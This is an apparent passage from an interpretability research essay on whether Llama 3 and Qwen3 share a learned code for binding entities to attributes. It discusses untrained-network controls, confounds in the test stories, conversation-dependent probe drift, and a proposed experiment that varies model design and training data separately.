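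Dai and colleagues' stories are harder for such a network because the wording varies. Their probes also worked across stories with different arrangements of the facts, where word shares should predict poorly. The fit in Llama 3 was best around layer 15, whereas the similarity between nearby tokens in Zuo and colleagues' untrained networks was almost perfect in every layer. So the grid is probably at least partly learned, but only a comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the R² comes from averaging.

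The control with random labels can't show this, because random labels are unrelated to the text and a probe will fail to predict them whether or not the network has been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard methods found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon's brain. In the paper's example, a probe on a randomly initialized BERT, an early Google language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Comparison with random networks eliminated some probe findings and made others substantially smaller.

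With B untrained networks, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to allow a result below 0.05. The paper also suggests a control that takes less compute, applying a random rotation to the activations, but this would be useless for the grid because a linear fit can rotate its weights to match, leaving its R² unchanged.

Averaging is less of a concern for the patching results. An untrained network can't produce the correct answer to where Jose lives, so an edit has no correct answer to change.

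### Design and data varied separately

Llama and Qwen share both design and training data, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains a similarity between them. Experiments on smaller networks can change one and hold the other fixed. Enouen and Galhotra changed only how a small model handles position, and this shifted the balance between positional and lexical retrieval. Li and Webb found that a transformer and a plain feed-forward network both developed binding labels, and that changes to the training data greatly weakened those labels.

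*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) gives another example of the influence of data, using artificial languages that generate sentences from a tree of rules. A transformer trained on sentences with varying tree shapes organized its activations "in a radically different way" from one trained on a single tree shape. Two models might therefore agree because their training texts have the same statistical structure, even if those texts have no documents in common.

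If any good predictor of language needs a code for order, then Llama and Qwen have converged for a reason that should extend to other language models, whereas the other explanations make their agreement an artefact. The same idea might explain linear directions for truth. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Ravfogel and colleagues, who argue from experiments on artificial data that such directions can arise simply because true statements tend to occur near other true statements.

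Alibaba has already trained models that differ in design but, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, not in pretraining data. Some Qwen3 models are dense, so every token passes through the whole network. Others are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only 8 of 128 small feed-forward networks per layer. If the grid looks the same in both kinds, it does not depend on this difference in design. The comparison would not test attention, which works the same way in both.

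### One writer, one set of choices, one team

Llama 3 and Qwen3 were also tested on the same stories. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the stories for the grid, and patterns in its writing could make the two models look alike. Dai and colleagues print six complete stories as samples, covering all five domains, and in each one "Lastly" introduces the third entity. A probe that detects only this word would predict 1.5 for the first two entities and 3 for the third, which gives an R² of 0.75 for the entity index. If "Meanwhile" always introduced the second entity, as it does in some of the samples, a probe could get a perfect score from these two words.

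The word "lastly" can't explain all the results, because steering also worked with plain tables and sentences that don't contain it. But such words may partly explain the near-perfect R² on the stories. Researchers could check this by having several people and several models write up the same facts, then fitting the probe on some writers' stories and testing it on the others'.

Reporting only the best layer can also inflate agreement, as it does for similarity between whole spaces. If chance scores averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and were independent across 32 layers, the best layer would score about 0.20. This inflation hardly matters for a nearly perfect fit, but matters more for steering, where Dai and colleagues searched for the best strength. Choosing the layer and strength on one set of stories and reporting results on another would remove the problem.

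Finally, the results for both families come from one team. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used partial least squares to find directions for numeric properties in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. With Dai, they then applied this method to the order of boxes and later to the grid. Using the same method on both models makes them easier to compare, but a mistake in the code or labels would affect both in the same way.

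Dai and colleagues, who have compared several methods, got similar results on the box texts in Llama2-7B with independent component analysis. This method finds directions along which the data vary independently and, like principal component analysis, uses no labels. Other teams have found codes for order with their own texts and methods. Feng and Steinhardt may have found the same code in Pythia and LLaMA, and Prakash and colleagues found one in Llama and Qwen. The grid has no comparable support. Zhou's experiments are the closest to an outside check, and at the end of the question they favoured a numbering of facts over a grid of people and relations.

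### After a conversation

Nearly all the binding results come from a single short text followed by a question. Lampinen and colleagues show why they may not extend to longer exchanges. They worked mainly with the largest Gemma 3 model and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers to yes/no questions from non-factual ones. To summarize how well the probe separated the two, they used

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

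where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the non-factual one. The margin is negative when the probe scores the false answers higher.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, and the margin became negative. The probe might have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the factual one, so they added opposite-day prompts to its training data to rule this out. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

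A script written by another model had effects similar to those of a conversation the model produced itself. A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues also found such changes in other model families, so Llama and Qwen might agree both on short texts and in how their representations change later in a conversation.

Bindings may be more stable than factuality, because where Jose lives doesn't depend on the role a chatbot is playing. But a conversation makes the entity index ambiguous. If a user mentions ten other people before telling the story of Sean and Jose, Jose is the second person in the story but the twelfth in the conversation. The user might also return to Jose later, or say that he has moved from Berlin to Austin.

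A researcher could fit the entity direction on stories alone, then test it on the same stories placed after conversations that mention no one, mention other people, or discuss Jose. If the direction fails only after other people have been mentioned, the models probably number entities from the beginning of the conversation. If it fails only when the conversation is about Jose, the result would resemble Lampinen and colleagues' finding. The researcher would also need to patch at each stage, because Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

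### Crossing data with design

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would train small language models from scratch with every combination of two designs and three collections of text:

| | English web text, first half | English web text, second half | Chinese web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style transformer | 2 models | 2 models | 2 models |
| Mostly recurrent network | 2 models | 2 models | 2 models |

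The two English halves would share no documents, and all the text would predate ChatGPT. Llama 3 and Qwen3 are too similar to learn much from comparing their designs, so the second design would replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which pass a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. The two models in each cell would differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text, and all twelve models would use the same tokenizer.

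*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of how models learn from other models, suggests that this is practical. It trained small models with the Llama 3 architecture on 50 billion tokens each, and repeated the experiment on 10 billion tokens with Qwen3 architectures of 0.4 to 1.2 billion parameters. Training twelve models on 50 billion tokens each would take 600 billion tokens, less than 2% of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. But models this small may not be able to keep twelve attributes apart. The researchers would have to check this first, and use larger models or shorter stories if necessary.

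The test stories would have three people and four relations, and several writers would write them in English and Chinese. The order of both the relations and the facts would vary, to separate order from meaning and position. The researchers would compare two models by computing the rank correlation between the 66 distances between cell averages in one model and the same distances in the other.

Before training, the researchers would publish the stories, the layer (halfway up, for example) and this measure. They would also run the analysis on 20 untrained networks of each design. Similarity between untrained networks shows how much comes from averaging and the stories, and similarity between two models in the same cell shows about how much one can expect at best. The possible outcomes would point to different explanations:

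| Outcome | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All trained pairs are similar, and untrained pairs are not | Learning to predict text leads to this arrangement |
| Only models with the same design are similar | The design produces it |
| Only models trained on the same half or the same language's collection are similar | It depends on particular documents |
| Models trained on different English halves are similar, but English and Chinese models are not | It depends on the statistics of the language |
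| Untrained pairs are as similar as trained ones | Averaging and the test stories produce it |
| Even models in the same cell are not similar | There is no common arrangement |

The first outcome would be the strongest evidence for a general property of language models. The last outcome would mean that the plots for Llama 3 and Qwen3 probably look similar because both models were fitted to the same grid of labels. Results could also fall in between, for example if design and data each explain part of the similarity.

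The researchers would also shift attributes from one cell to another in each model and count how often the answer changes as predicted, to test whether the models use the arrangement. They could then repeat the comparison with the same stories and measure on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. If Llama and Qwen were much more similar to each other than either was to Pythia, their shared design, more recent data or greater ability could explain it. If all three pairs were about equally similar, chatbot text and instruction training would be unlikely to explain the similarity, since Pythia had neither.
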